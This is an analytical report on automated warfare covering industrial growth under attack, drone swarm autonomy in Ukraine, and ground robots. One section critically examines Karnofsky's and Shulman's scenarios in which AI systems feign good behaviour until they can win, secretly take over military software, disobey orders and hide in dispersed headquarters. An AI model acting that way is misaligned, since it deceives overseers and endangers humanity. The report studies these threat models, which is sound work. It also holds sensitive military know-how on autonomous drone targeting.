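An industry that doubles in a year grows by about 5.9% a month. If an enemy destroys 3% of its plant each month, it grows by 2.9% a month and takes about two years to double. With losses of 5.9% a month it stops growing, and with losses of 8% it shrinks by half in a little under three years. Binder's growth rates already account for ordinary wear, so these losses are additional.

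War also slows growth without any bombing, because output that goes into drones can't go into factories, so an army of machines has to choose between fighting harder now and growing faster. By Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, or grows about 3.5% a month. If the other half went into weapons, losing about 3.5% of its factories each month would stop its growth.

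If the machines' side starts with a tenth of its enemy's industry and the enemy doesn't grow, it must double its own industry about 3.3 times to catch up (2^3.3 is about 10). At one doubling a year, that takes 3.3 years, or more than six and a half if it also loses 3% of its plant a month. If it loses nothing but the enemy's industry doubles every three years, catching up takes about five years. If both sides double every year, the machines' side stays at a tenth of its enemy's industry.

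Destroying weapons and destroying factories have very different effects over time. Suppose a side has doubled its weapons output every year and still has all 1,000 weapons it has ever made. The table shows how many it would have later if it lost nothing, lost every weapon today, or kept its weapons but lost half its factories. It assumes that the surviving factories keep doubling every year.

| Time from now | No losses | Every weapon lost today | Half the factories lost today |
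|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,059 | 59 | 1,030 |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 years | 8,000 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| 6 years | 64,000 | 63,000 | 32,500 |

For about the first 19 months, losing its weapons leaves this side weaker than losing half its factories would. After that, losing the factories leaves it weaker, by a margin that keeps growing. Losing an entire army of machines in one battle would therefore probably decide a six-month war, but may make little difference in a six-year one.

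Some industries also matter more than others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, and the slowest one caps the growth of the whole economy. Power generation is slow to expand because it needs so much equipment. Losing a tenth of the power supply would probably hold back growth for longer than losing a tenth of the robot factories, since the economy could replace those sooner.

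### The robot armies that people might build

Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman apply this kind of reasoning to a war in which AI systems turn against people. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker that became Coefficient Giving, makes his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to defeat humanity and can coordinate with one another, and asks whether they could succeed without being smarter than people.

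Karnofsky thinks they could, because of their numbers. Training a powerful AI system takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research to use them more efficiently. He concludes that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

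These copies are software, so they can't hold ground or fire a gun. Karnofsky expects people to give them most of the physical means they lack, because it would be profitable to put AI systems in charge of companies, robots and perhaps military drones. The AI systems would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning. To win, they would need what he calls headquarters, sites where they could run computers and factories and build military equipment without people shutting them down.

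In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman describes how people might come to build the army. Rival governments distrust each other, and each fears being left helpless against a country with automated industry. A government with a comfortable lead might not build robot forces that could one day overthrow it, but a government in a close race is more likely to take the risk. If AI systems have secretly gained control of the software by then, the takeover may happen when a largely automated military receives a command and "the order is not obeyed".

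Elsewhere in the interview, Shulman told Patel that so many robots might come from the car industry, which produces more than 60 million vehicles a year. Going by weight, he estimates that it could make about a billion human-sized robots. People would do much of the early physical work, following instructions from AI through a headset. Once robots did more physical work in total than people, he thinks their number could double within months.

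Weight is a crude measure because a robot needs many more precision joints than a car does. A later section covers how many of these joints factories can make. The story about governments is more convincing. States have often built weapons that frightened them because they were more afraid of a rival getting them first. Shulman put the chance of AI taking over by force at about one in four or one in five.

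### The war might end before the factories matter

New factories take time to affect a war, and the weapons that already exist might settle it first. Binder's own results support this objection. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal to grow at full speed, so it would have to change what it produces first. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, doubling energy output would take at least two years after full automation, and more plausibly four or five. The stock of robots would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within the first few years. Growth would approach a doubling every year only after the first doubling.

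The usual reply is that people would build the machines long before any fighting starts, as Karnofsky and Shulman both expect. A state could also build its machines before attacking a neighbour. This answers the objection but changes the argument. If one side has an overwhelming force on the first day, what its factories built before the war decides the outcome, and how fast each side replaces its losses hardly matters.

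Between states, the reply changes the question to whose economy starts doubling first. Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. That is true once both economies are doubling every year, but it overstates the early advantage, because energy output in his own model less than doubles in the first two years.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a smaller lead might be enough. They suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. If so, one extra doubling might decide the war. But that advantage would come from better weapons, and the replacement argument was supposed to work with ordinary ones.

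### Factories can't run away

A factory is much easier to find and hit than a small drone, a point Shulman raises himself. He told Patel that the United States failed to suppress insurgents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could destroy any fixed position in both wars. An AI's data centres and factories would be fixed positions. He thinks AI systems would be most vulnerable early on, while they still depended on large data centres that people could identify, which would give them a reason to stay hidden.

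Karnofsky answers on Cold Takes that the AI systems could spread across several headquarters, some underground and some officially owned by human allies. The systems might also become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments already hesitate to attack some small countries. Shulman suggests that a few remote sites might hold enough equipment to rebuild industry after everything else was lost. He calls this "a very extreme technological demand", because the equipment would have to be either enormous or far more advanced than anything today.

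Computers are much easier to scatter and hide than the heavy industry in Binder's calculation. In his fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery make up more than a third of output, and it also needs metalworks and power plants. Small hidden workshops could keep a guerrilla force supplied, but they would probably not double every year. To grow at the full rate, an army of machines would need large, visible plants and would have to protect them from the start.

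### People can mobilise industry too

People could also expand their industry during the war, which the argument often overlooks. In the Second World War, American civilian factories converted to military production over several years, and Shulman points out that they did so without AI. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage requires human workers and good software but no new robots. A state that still had trustworthy AI could therefore aim for much of the tenfold gain while its enemy was building robot factories. In Karnofsky's scenario, people might not have that option, because the AI systems they relied on for help could be working with the enemy.

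Binder replies that human industry eventually runs out of workers. A small country with automated factories could then field more firepower than a much more populous one without them. This is probably true in the long run, but the populous country may be able to automate too, and it would start with more factories, power stations and mines.

If both countries automate, the one that reinvests more grows faster. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two economies start at the same size, one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. Davidson and MacAskill say authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race.

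By then neither side's army would consist mainly of people. A country that automated its industry and forces to avoid defeat would also run the risk that worries Shulman, since its survival would depend on whether the machines obeyed.

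## How far drone swarms can act on their own

An army that can build machines quickly still has to find people to run them, unless the machines can run themselves. In Ukraine, one strike with an FPV drone typically takes three to six people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in June 2026, lists a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the attack. Software could take over much of this work, but so far it has advanced much further in flying than in choosing targets.

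By November 2026, both armies in Ukraine were using terminal guidance for the last stretch of a drone's flight. Some Ukrainian units also flew small groups of drones under one operator, and one company had tested groups of up to 25. Russia had probably used drones that find and attack targets without an operator, in groups of six or seven. Neither army had shown a swarm of hundreds.

### Software for the last stretch

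Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, makes a typical system consisting of a camera and a small computer, which together cost $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone until a target such as a truck appears on the screen, then flips a switch. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

Remote control often fails in these last seconds. The radio link may drop, and even when it holds, the pilot's picture can lag two or three seconds behind events. Onboard software avoids both problems.

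*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, is the source of the best-known figures on how much this helps. It gives a rise in the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Bondar took these figures from interviews rather than a trial. She conducted dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different organisations agreed on the numbers. Some of the companies sell the software.

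The figures are also not quite consistent. The report says the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but a rise from 15% to 75% would be a fivefold gain. Pilots at the front told Bondar that FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. For a skilled pilot, reaching 75% would mean 1.5 to 2.5 times as many hits, so the software probably helps beginners most. "Hit" is also a loose term here, because the software can usually get a drone to a tank or a trench but not to a chosen weak point on it.

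The early users may not have been typical either. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it ordered that year. If the best crews got them first, some of the improvement was due to the crews' skill.

Still, the software probably helps a good deal, because it removes known causes of failure and both armies have adopted it widely. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. That estimate doesn't measure deliveries. By June 2026, though, CSIS described target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine.

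Russia has done something similar with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), every mass-produced version has basic homing software, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. Once the operator locks onto a moving object that stands out from the background, the software follows it, but it can't tell a tank from a truck.

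### What a group of drones has to do

Terminal guidance makes each drone more useful, but to work as a swarm, drones also need to find their way, avoid each other, divide up the targets and carry on when some are lost or the radio fails.

Navigation is hard for drones in Ukraine because both sides jam satellite signals. Many drones instead compare their camera's view with stored images of the ground, or estimate how far they have flown from how the ground moves across the image. Fog, snow, darkness and height all make this harder. The American company Skydio's system at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera picked out too little detail from higher up. Improvements raised the limit to 300 metres.

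Russia is working on the same problem and has put magnetometers, which work as electronic compasses, on its Geran attack drones, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Ukraine also expects Russia to start using an optical navigation module on a large scale at night. Ukraine's long-range drones already do much of their navigation by camera. But a person still does most of the flying when the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly used in up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, makes its final approach.

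Before takeoff, software can give each drone its own route, height or departure time, which is a fairly simple way to avoid collisions. Drones that react to each other in the air can cope with more surprises, but they need better sensors and more computing power.

Dividing targets among missiles can be simple too. Britain's Brimstone antitank missile has been able to do it for more than 20 years. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. This fixed order is less useful when a missile fails on the way, because the others cannot detect that its target was not hit.

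To make up for losses, drones have to detect them. Many designs use a mesh network, in which each drone passes on data for its neighbours, so that messages can take another route if one drone disappears. Communication gets harder as the group grows, because there is more data to send over the same jammed frequencies. Three drones make 3 pairs, 25 make 300, and 300 make 44,850, though a mesh doesn't need every pair to be in direct contact. The Economist article in The Straits Times gives this difficulty as the main reason some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away.

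Drones also need a rule for what to do when the radio fails completely. Calling off the attack is often safest for bystanders. But in Ukraine radio links fail so often that an army whose drones always called off the attack would lose much of the benefit of a swarm.

### Groups in use and on trial

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the companies that sell them and the armies that use them.

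| System | What the software does | What a person does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Coordinates the drones and carries out the attack | Finds or approves the target | Combat with three drones, tests with up to 25 |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Plans routes and holds drones over an area | Picks targets and orders the strike | Combat |
| Multi-drone control (Ukraine) | Plans routes and prevents collisions | Flies each drone in the last minutes | Cargo deliveries |
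| Nemyx (United States) | Shares out targets and replaces lost drones | Selects the targets | Demonstrations, possibly combat in Ukraine |
| V2U (Russia) | Searches, picks a target and attacks | Launches the drone | Combat |

A single operator controls Swarmer's group of three drones, using the scout to find a target that the two bombers then attack automatically. The Straits Times dates the first reported success to September 2025. The company's chief executive, Alex Fink, says its technology has been in combat since April 2024, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). He may be counting earlier versions in which pilots carried out the attacks manually, as some users still do. Swarmer has been listed on the Nasdaq since early 2026, so Fink needs to persuade investors as well as soldiers.

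Fink doesn't claim that the software can judge which targets matter, and he wants people to keep making that decision. The Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov gives an independent description in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). He writes that Swarmer's Styx system can divide up scouting and attacking, change routes and react to losses without a separate order for each step. He sees this as the beginning of real swarm behaviour, but on a small scale.

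Flying three drones as a group doesn't reduce the crew much. According to CSIS's list, three drones would normally need three pilots and three other people. Replacing the pilots with one operator cuts the crew from six to four. With 25 drones, the same change would cut the crew from 28 to four, although the three other people could hardly prepare that many drones quickly. Large reductions in crew therefore depend on groups much larger than those used in combat so far.

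Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, leaves more to the operator. Its drones fly to an area, circle there and exchange data by radio until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A Ukrainian operator with the call sign Samosud says Pasika has worked very well against massed Russian assaults that moved too fast for crews sending drones one at a time. His account suggests that having many drones ready in one place at once is useful even if people choose every target.

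The newest official account, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes a simpler system. An operator marks an area on a map and the software plans the routes. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with a click and flies each one by hand for the final minutes.

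The ministry says the technology helped one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its cargo deliveries within a month, but it doesn't say how many deliveries or drones were involved. An operator still has to fly the last minutes of each trip by hand. If each arrival took three minutes, one person could handle at most 20 drones an hour, however many were in the air. The ministry doesn't describe the drones dividing up tasks, so this is closer to automated massed flight than to a swarm.

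### A drone with no operator

Russia's V2U is the best evidence that a drone can carry out an entire attack on its own in combat. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, which could have linked them to an operator. Those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other radio link. A drone without a link can keep attacking when control signals are jammed, but nobody can call off the attack.

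The V2U carries a small Nvidia computer, which reportedly runs a version of YOLO, a widely used image-recognition program. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Those later drones had no radio, so it is fairly clear that nobody was steering them. It is harder to tell how they chose their targets, since a drone could also fly to a place that someone had programmed before launch.

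The drones also seem to cooperate. They fly in groups of six or seven at different heights, which keeps them in view of each other's cameras. If air defences hit one, the others scatter and then regroup. The Straits Times interprets the colours on their wings as an order of priority for attacking targets. Bondar thinks the colours may help the cameras tell one drone from another, but says this is an inference. Both explanations could be true.

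Cooperating by sight gets around jamming, but it probably limits how large and spread out a group can be, because the drones have to stay close enough to see each other. Smoke or fog could break up the group.

In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have played some part. A similar attack by the later version, without modems, would be stronger evidence.

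CSIS's reports seem to disagree about what the V2U has achieved. In March 2025, Bondar wrote that systems in use in Ukraine typically didn't run the whole sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target by themselves. In her April 2026 report, she describes the V2U as a likely exception. But in their June paper, she and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. Later in the paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

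Whether the later V2U counts as autonomous depends largely on the definition. It probably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande use a stricter one, under which a machine must take a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack. The V2U probably can search and strike without an operator, but nobody has shown how reliably it does so or how often it hits the wrong target.

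Fully autonomous Ukrainian drones may have killed people before the V2U appeared, but this claim rests on one developer's account. Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("No operator and no link"), reports that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that the deaths may have occurred in a battlefield test about two years earlier.

Other Russian claims have not yet led to a swarm known to be in use. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented a plan for a large uncrewed aircraft, the Grom, that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 the company took on a partner to develop swarm software, and the Grom was still in development in 2024. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had used the system, and nothing Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS confirmed its use.

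### American demonstrations

In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video from its Swarm Forge programme in which several FPV drones hit targets in quick succession. The drones used Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says the drones exchange data, attack in order of priority and take over the targets of any that are lost. If that works under jamming, drones running Nemyx are a swarm in the strict sense. A short official video can't show whether it does, or how many attempts failed.

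Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of the computer kits that Nemyx runs on, and The Straits Times says Ukrainian units may already be using its swarming feature. The kits also provide navigation and terminal guidance for single drones, so a unit that has them isn't necessarily using them for swarming.

The American government plans to spend far more on autonomous drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. But the armed forces would also have to reorganise to use such drones well, and the Carnegie Endowment warned in August that it might be too late to start reorganising once a major war had begun.

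Demonstrations need to be interpreted with the same care in every country. If a large Chinese formation held its shape in the air, for example, that would show that the drones could keep their distance from one another, but not that they could share out targets or keep working after losing contact.

### How soon, and whether swarms are worth the trouble

Ukrainian officials expect swarms to arrive fairly soon. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on them and the first should be in service by the end of the year. Swarmer's group of three arguably met that deadline. But in May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said swarms were still in the test phase. Andriy Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said "a massive deployment is possible in the coming years".

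At the same conference in Lviv, Azhnyuk called swarms "completely overrated" and said they make a good science fiction story. He wants very large numbers of drones that can each carry out a whole mission alone. He thinks swarming is one possible feature among many, and that people who concentrate on it miss the larger change.

Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Azhnyuk's company makes equipment for individual drones and Fink's makes software that coordinates them. But a simple calculation helps show when each is likely to be right.

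Suppose 20 drones attack 20 targets, and each drone has a 75% chance of destroying the target it attacks. If the drones coordinate so that each takes a different target, they destroy 15 on average. If each picks a target at random, several pick the same one, and they destroy about 11 on average. It would take about 37 uncoordinated drones to destroy 15, 17 more than with coordination.

An army with plenty of cheap drones might just send the extra 17. It could also assign each drone its own patch of ground before takeoff, which would avoid most of the duplication without a radio link. Both options support Azhnyuk's view. Coordination becomes more valuable when the drones are expensive, or when the targets move quickly and bunch together, as in the assaults Samosud described.

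Both approaches still need software that can recognise a target and decide whether it is worth attacking. If one drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, a swarm that shares the error might send several drones after the tractor rather than one. Fink's caution about target selection applies as much to Azhnyuk's drones as to his own, and for now target selection seems a bigger obstacle to replacing operators than the lack of coordination.

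### What would count as evidence of a swarm

Veselov points out that drones following synchronised plans can look like a swarm to someone on the ground, even if they exchange no data. Russia's Shahed raids vary their routes and heights and mix in decoys, but he finds no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets after losses. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones at once, and he credits its success to 18 months of preparation.

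Even close-up video can mislead viewers about whether software or a person was steering a drone. Russia's ZALA says its Lancet drones have hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest that software was steering the Lancets at the end. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

Flight records would be much better evidence. They could show that after one drone was lost, another changed course to attack the lost drone's target without a new order from the operator. Recovered drones could confirm what radios and software the group carried. The same behaviour would have to appear in many attacks, including some under heavy jamming, because a single success could come from good planning or luck.

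Staffing records could also be evidence of autonomy. If a unit began to fly 25 drones at a time with the crew it once needed for three, that would be hard to explain without a real advance in autonomy. A unit could also fly similar missions with the coordination software on and off and compare the results. If the drones hit no more targets with it on, Azhnyuk's low opinion of swarms would look right, even if the drones were working together.

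## What ground robots can do, and whether large ones should walk

Small drones do most of the killing in Ukraine, but soldiers still sit in dugouts, and their food and ammunition have to cross the kill zone. Ground robots now carry much of these supplies. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that they carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026, according to Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (2026). In October the army completed 31,398, about one every 85 seconds, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

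Robots unaccompanied by infantry have also attacked Russian positions, and once they took prisoners. It is less clear whether they could replace the soldiers in the dugouts. The largest test so far, an attack by 28 armed robots in late October 2026, seems to have failed.

### Carrying supplies and the wounded

Fighting is a small part of what ground robots do. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). When Fedorov, as defence minister, announced more than 9,000 robot missions for March 2026, he was talking about logistics and evacuation, as quoted in Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* instead describes those missions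 as the work of robots with explosives, machine guns or rockets.

The robots are useful because larger vehicles do not survive the trip to the front. Trucks stop well short of it, and their loads move to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 km to reach or leave their positions. The German broadcaster DW reports that different types of robot carry 200 to 700 kg. If a soldier carries 20 kg, the figure used in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a 200 kg load replaces ten trips on foot. The 3rd Assault Brigade says its robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later, and soldiers would need 15,000 trips to carry the larger amount.

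The 3rd Assault Brigade also says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that soldiers of another unit, the Lava regiment, put robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. Either the brigade is far ahead of the rest of the army, or the 0.3% is a share of all journeys by wounded soldiers, including the later ones to hospital by ambulance and train.

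Defense News reports that Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%. War on the Rocks traces this number to a 2024 model of what systematic use could achieve, so it isn't a measured result. Robots still very likely prevent some casualties, because they make supply runs that soldiers would otherwise make.

The number of people running and repairing the robots has probably grown. Between January and May 2026, the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230, and each unit needs operators and mechanics. Repairs are awkward because the army has about 550 models from 270 manufacturers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). A Ukrainian officer quoted there complains that the motors, power connectors and even the nuts and bolts differ. War on the Rocks says that common standards let the robots work increasingly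 as a single fleet. This may be true of software, since one system called Delta plans and tracks their missions, but shared software does little to help a mechanic who has the wrong motor.

### How many come back

The monthly totals don't include a loss rate, because units earn points for successful missions and have no reason to log failed ones. Reports from individual units vary widely.

Near Kupiansk, ground robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four because of FPV drones and mines, according to a robot commander in the Khartiia brigade cited in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026). If each robot is lost on its last mission, the risk of loss per mission has risen from 7 or 8% to between 25 and 33%.

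Several articles give a worse figure, that robots fail to arrive four times in five. The Lowy Institute attributes it to one officer and limits it to "some conditions". An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) identifies him as a deputy battalion commander in the 38th Marine Brigade, who was talking about attempts to evacuate the wounded. His figure doesn't cover supply runs, and a robot that fails to arrive may still return.

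Neither rate can be typical of the whole army. If every robot lasted three or four missions, the army would have lost roughly 8,000 to 10,000 in October. Zelensky has announced production of 50,000 robots for 2026, or about 4,200 a month. Unless the army was running down its stock, it must have completed at least seven missions for every robot it lost, and more if factories produced fewer robots than planned.

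The acceptable loss rate also depends on the cargo. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh completed a 64 km mission and brought him back alive. Few commanders would hesitate to lose six robots to rescue a person, but that would be far too many to lose delivering water.

Russia also uses ground robots, on a smaller scale, but counts of its losses are unreliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, while its General Staff's tally for the whole war was 3,213 on 23 November, as Vivdych notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026). A hit doesn't always destroy a robot, which may explain part of the difference.

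### Why driving is harder than flying

Ground robots have to cross craters, clay and fallen trees that aerial drones fly over. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* reports that a robot carrying the soldier got stuck in mud in the middle of an open field. The crew sent a second robot to pull it out, and the evacuation took more than six hours.

The trips are also long. Designers built many early robots to work within 2 to 5 km of their operator, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the kill zone. The Lowy Institute describes one Termit robot that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, almost five hours a trip. The operator needs a working link throughout, because the robot may stop on an exposed road if the video fails. Units switch between radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relay drones,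 but since mid-2026 Russia has had jammers that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use.

Software can take over some of the driving. The Lava regiment says one of its robots drove nearly 20 km on a combat mission without an operator's help. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. This method suits a supply road that robots use every night. It would be much less useful in an attack across ground that nobody has scanned, and a new crater can make any scan out of date.

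### Attacks without infantry

Khartiia carried out what it called its first fully robotic operation near Kharkiv in December 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024) reports that dozens of machines took part, including robots that laid or cleared mines, robots with gun turrets and several kinds of aerial drone. The crews worked from a second line. CSIS found that people steered the ground robots by hand, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

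The capture that Zelensky announced in April 2026 had happened the previous summer. The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP* (2026) gives the 3rd Assault Brigade's account. Two infantry assaults on the position had failed, and soldiers had been killed. The brigade then sent four robots, each with 30 kg of explosives. One blew up the entrance to a bunker and another stopped outside it, and the remaining Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. No Ukrainian died in the robot attack. The brigade calls this a world first, a claim that Kottasová and colleagues consider hard to corroborate.

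By April the brigade's robot company, NC13, claimed more than 100 attacks with ground robots. In the largest attacks it sent five or six explosive robots at a time, along with others carrying guns. The company said Russian soldiers had repeatedly mistaken this for an infantry assault and left their positions.

### The attack by 28 robots

The October 2026 attack was several times larger. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) gives the most careful account. Robots from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, to which the 3rd Assault Brigade belongs, reportedly advanced on the Russian 20th Army near Lyman. Eighteen of them carried two disposable antitank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. Russian scouts spotted them, and FPV drones and drones that drop munitions stopped the attack.

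Nearly all of this information comes from the Russian side. Yuri Podolyaka, a pro-Russian blogger, was circulating the footage by 1 November, and a Russian military channel added the list of weapons four days later. One Ukrainian site, using Russian material, dates the attack to 28 October. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, says it happened on or shortly before 30 October and calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind. As of 6 November, Ukraine's command had not confirmed it, so "confirmed" can mean little more than that there is video. The video is a Russian montage of drones hitting robots, and Axe says it doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack. Defence24 says it is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part.

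If the Russian account is broadly right, the failure isn't surprising. The Droid TW 12.7, a tracked Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, has a top speed of about 4 mph, so it needs almost 20 minutes to cover two kilometres. An FPV drone needs a minute or two. Shpodareva reports that Lieutenant Andrii Kopych, who commands a company of ground robots in Khartiia, says FPV drones very easily hit anything that moves on the battlefield. Twenty-eight robots in the open are also easier to notice than three.

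Robots did better in Operation Vivaldi, the counteroffensive that the same corps had just finished in the same area. The corps retook 277 square kilometres, by its commander's count. Heavy bomber drones carried some attack robots over the front and set them down more than 10 km behind Russian lines, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026). The corps also had infantry, and its jamming units reportedly disrupted more than 20,000 Russian drone missions. These are the corps' own claims, but they fit the explanation that ground robots can attack when other units have dealt with the enemy's drones.

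Axe thinks the next 28 robots may get through, since Ukraine can bear the losses and keep trying. He is right about the losses, because at the announced rate of production Ukrainian factories make 28 robots in about five hours. But a second attack would probably end like the first if the Russian drones were still there. Axe makes a more useful point when he argues that control matters more than the vehicles. Radio and satellite links can be jammed, and fibre-optic cable catches on trees and stones and breaks, so Ukrainians now fit several communication systems to each robot. With one operator per robot, an attack by 28 needs at least 28 people who can all keep their links working at once.

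Russia doesn't seem to have tried anything similar. Its army used tracked robots with grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024, but Shpodareva finds no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of armed robots.

### Taking ground and holding it

After most successful robot attacks, infantry moved in. Khartiia attacked a position with robots in December 2024, and its people then entered it and found Russian bodies, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*. In an operation called Alphabet, operators steered a robot more than 20 km and blew up a Russian shelter with 12 antitank mines, and infantry then secured the site, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine erased an entire Russian unit*.

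Kopych describes the same division of labour at Kupiansk. About ten Russians had settled into buildings where artillery and small drones could hardly reach them. His company spent several days planning an attack with a heavy aerial drone and two explosive robots, whose operators stayed more than 40 km away. A Khartiia group then went in on foot, as planned. The robots took over the most dangerous part of the attack but did not replace the infantry.

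The best evidence that a robot can hold ground comes from one armed with a machine gun, which the 3rd Army Corps says held off a Russian advance for 45 days. BGR identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7 at an undisclosed location. It needed light maintenance and a recharge every two days. It fired in response to requests from command and observation posts, so people or other sensors were watching the ground for it. It was therefore a remote machine gun in a position that soldiers kept supplied, though keeping a gunner out of a trench for six weeks was still impressive.

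Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, thinks ground robots would struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. The comparison is good because a tank can stop people from crossing a field but can't search a cellar. Near Lyman, Russian soldiers had slipped past Ukrainian positions in ones and twos before Operation Vivaldi, and Ukrainian forces had to find them one by one. A robot with a camera close to the ground could easily miss a man crawling through a tree line.

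Much of the Ukrainian front, though, needs little more than a soldier or a robot to fire on anyone who crosses. Few soldiers hold it now, and many front-line units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have, according to Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. Robots could reduce that number further. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has said that units that make full use of robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. A 30% cut is plausible for a static line, but an 80% cut would need robots that can change their own batteries, clear their own jams and search a building, and nobody has shown one doing all of that in combat.

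### Sixty years of walking machines

Since mud and craters stop so many wheeled and tracked robots, legs look like an obvious answer. Armies have paid for them several times.

In the 1960s General Electric built a four-legged "walking truck" for the US Army, which wanted to carry loads over ground too rough for wheels. It weighed about 1.4 tonnes and stood more than three metres tall. The operator sat inside and moved the machine's legs with his own arms and legs, and the controls pushed back so he could feel what the feet were touching. It could climb over obstacles, but controlling four legs at once wore the operator out within minutes, and its hydraulic power came from outside the machine. The Army never put it into service.

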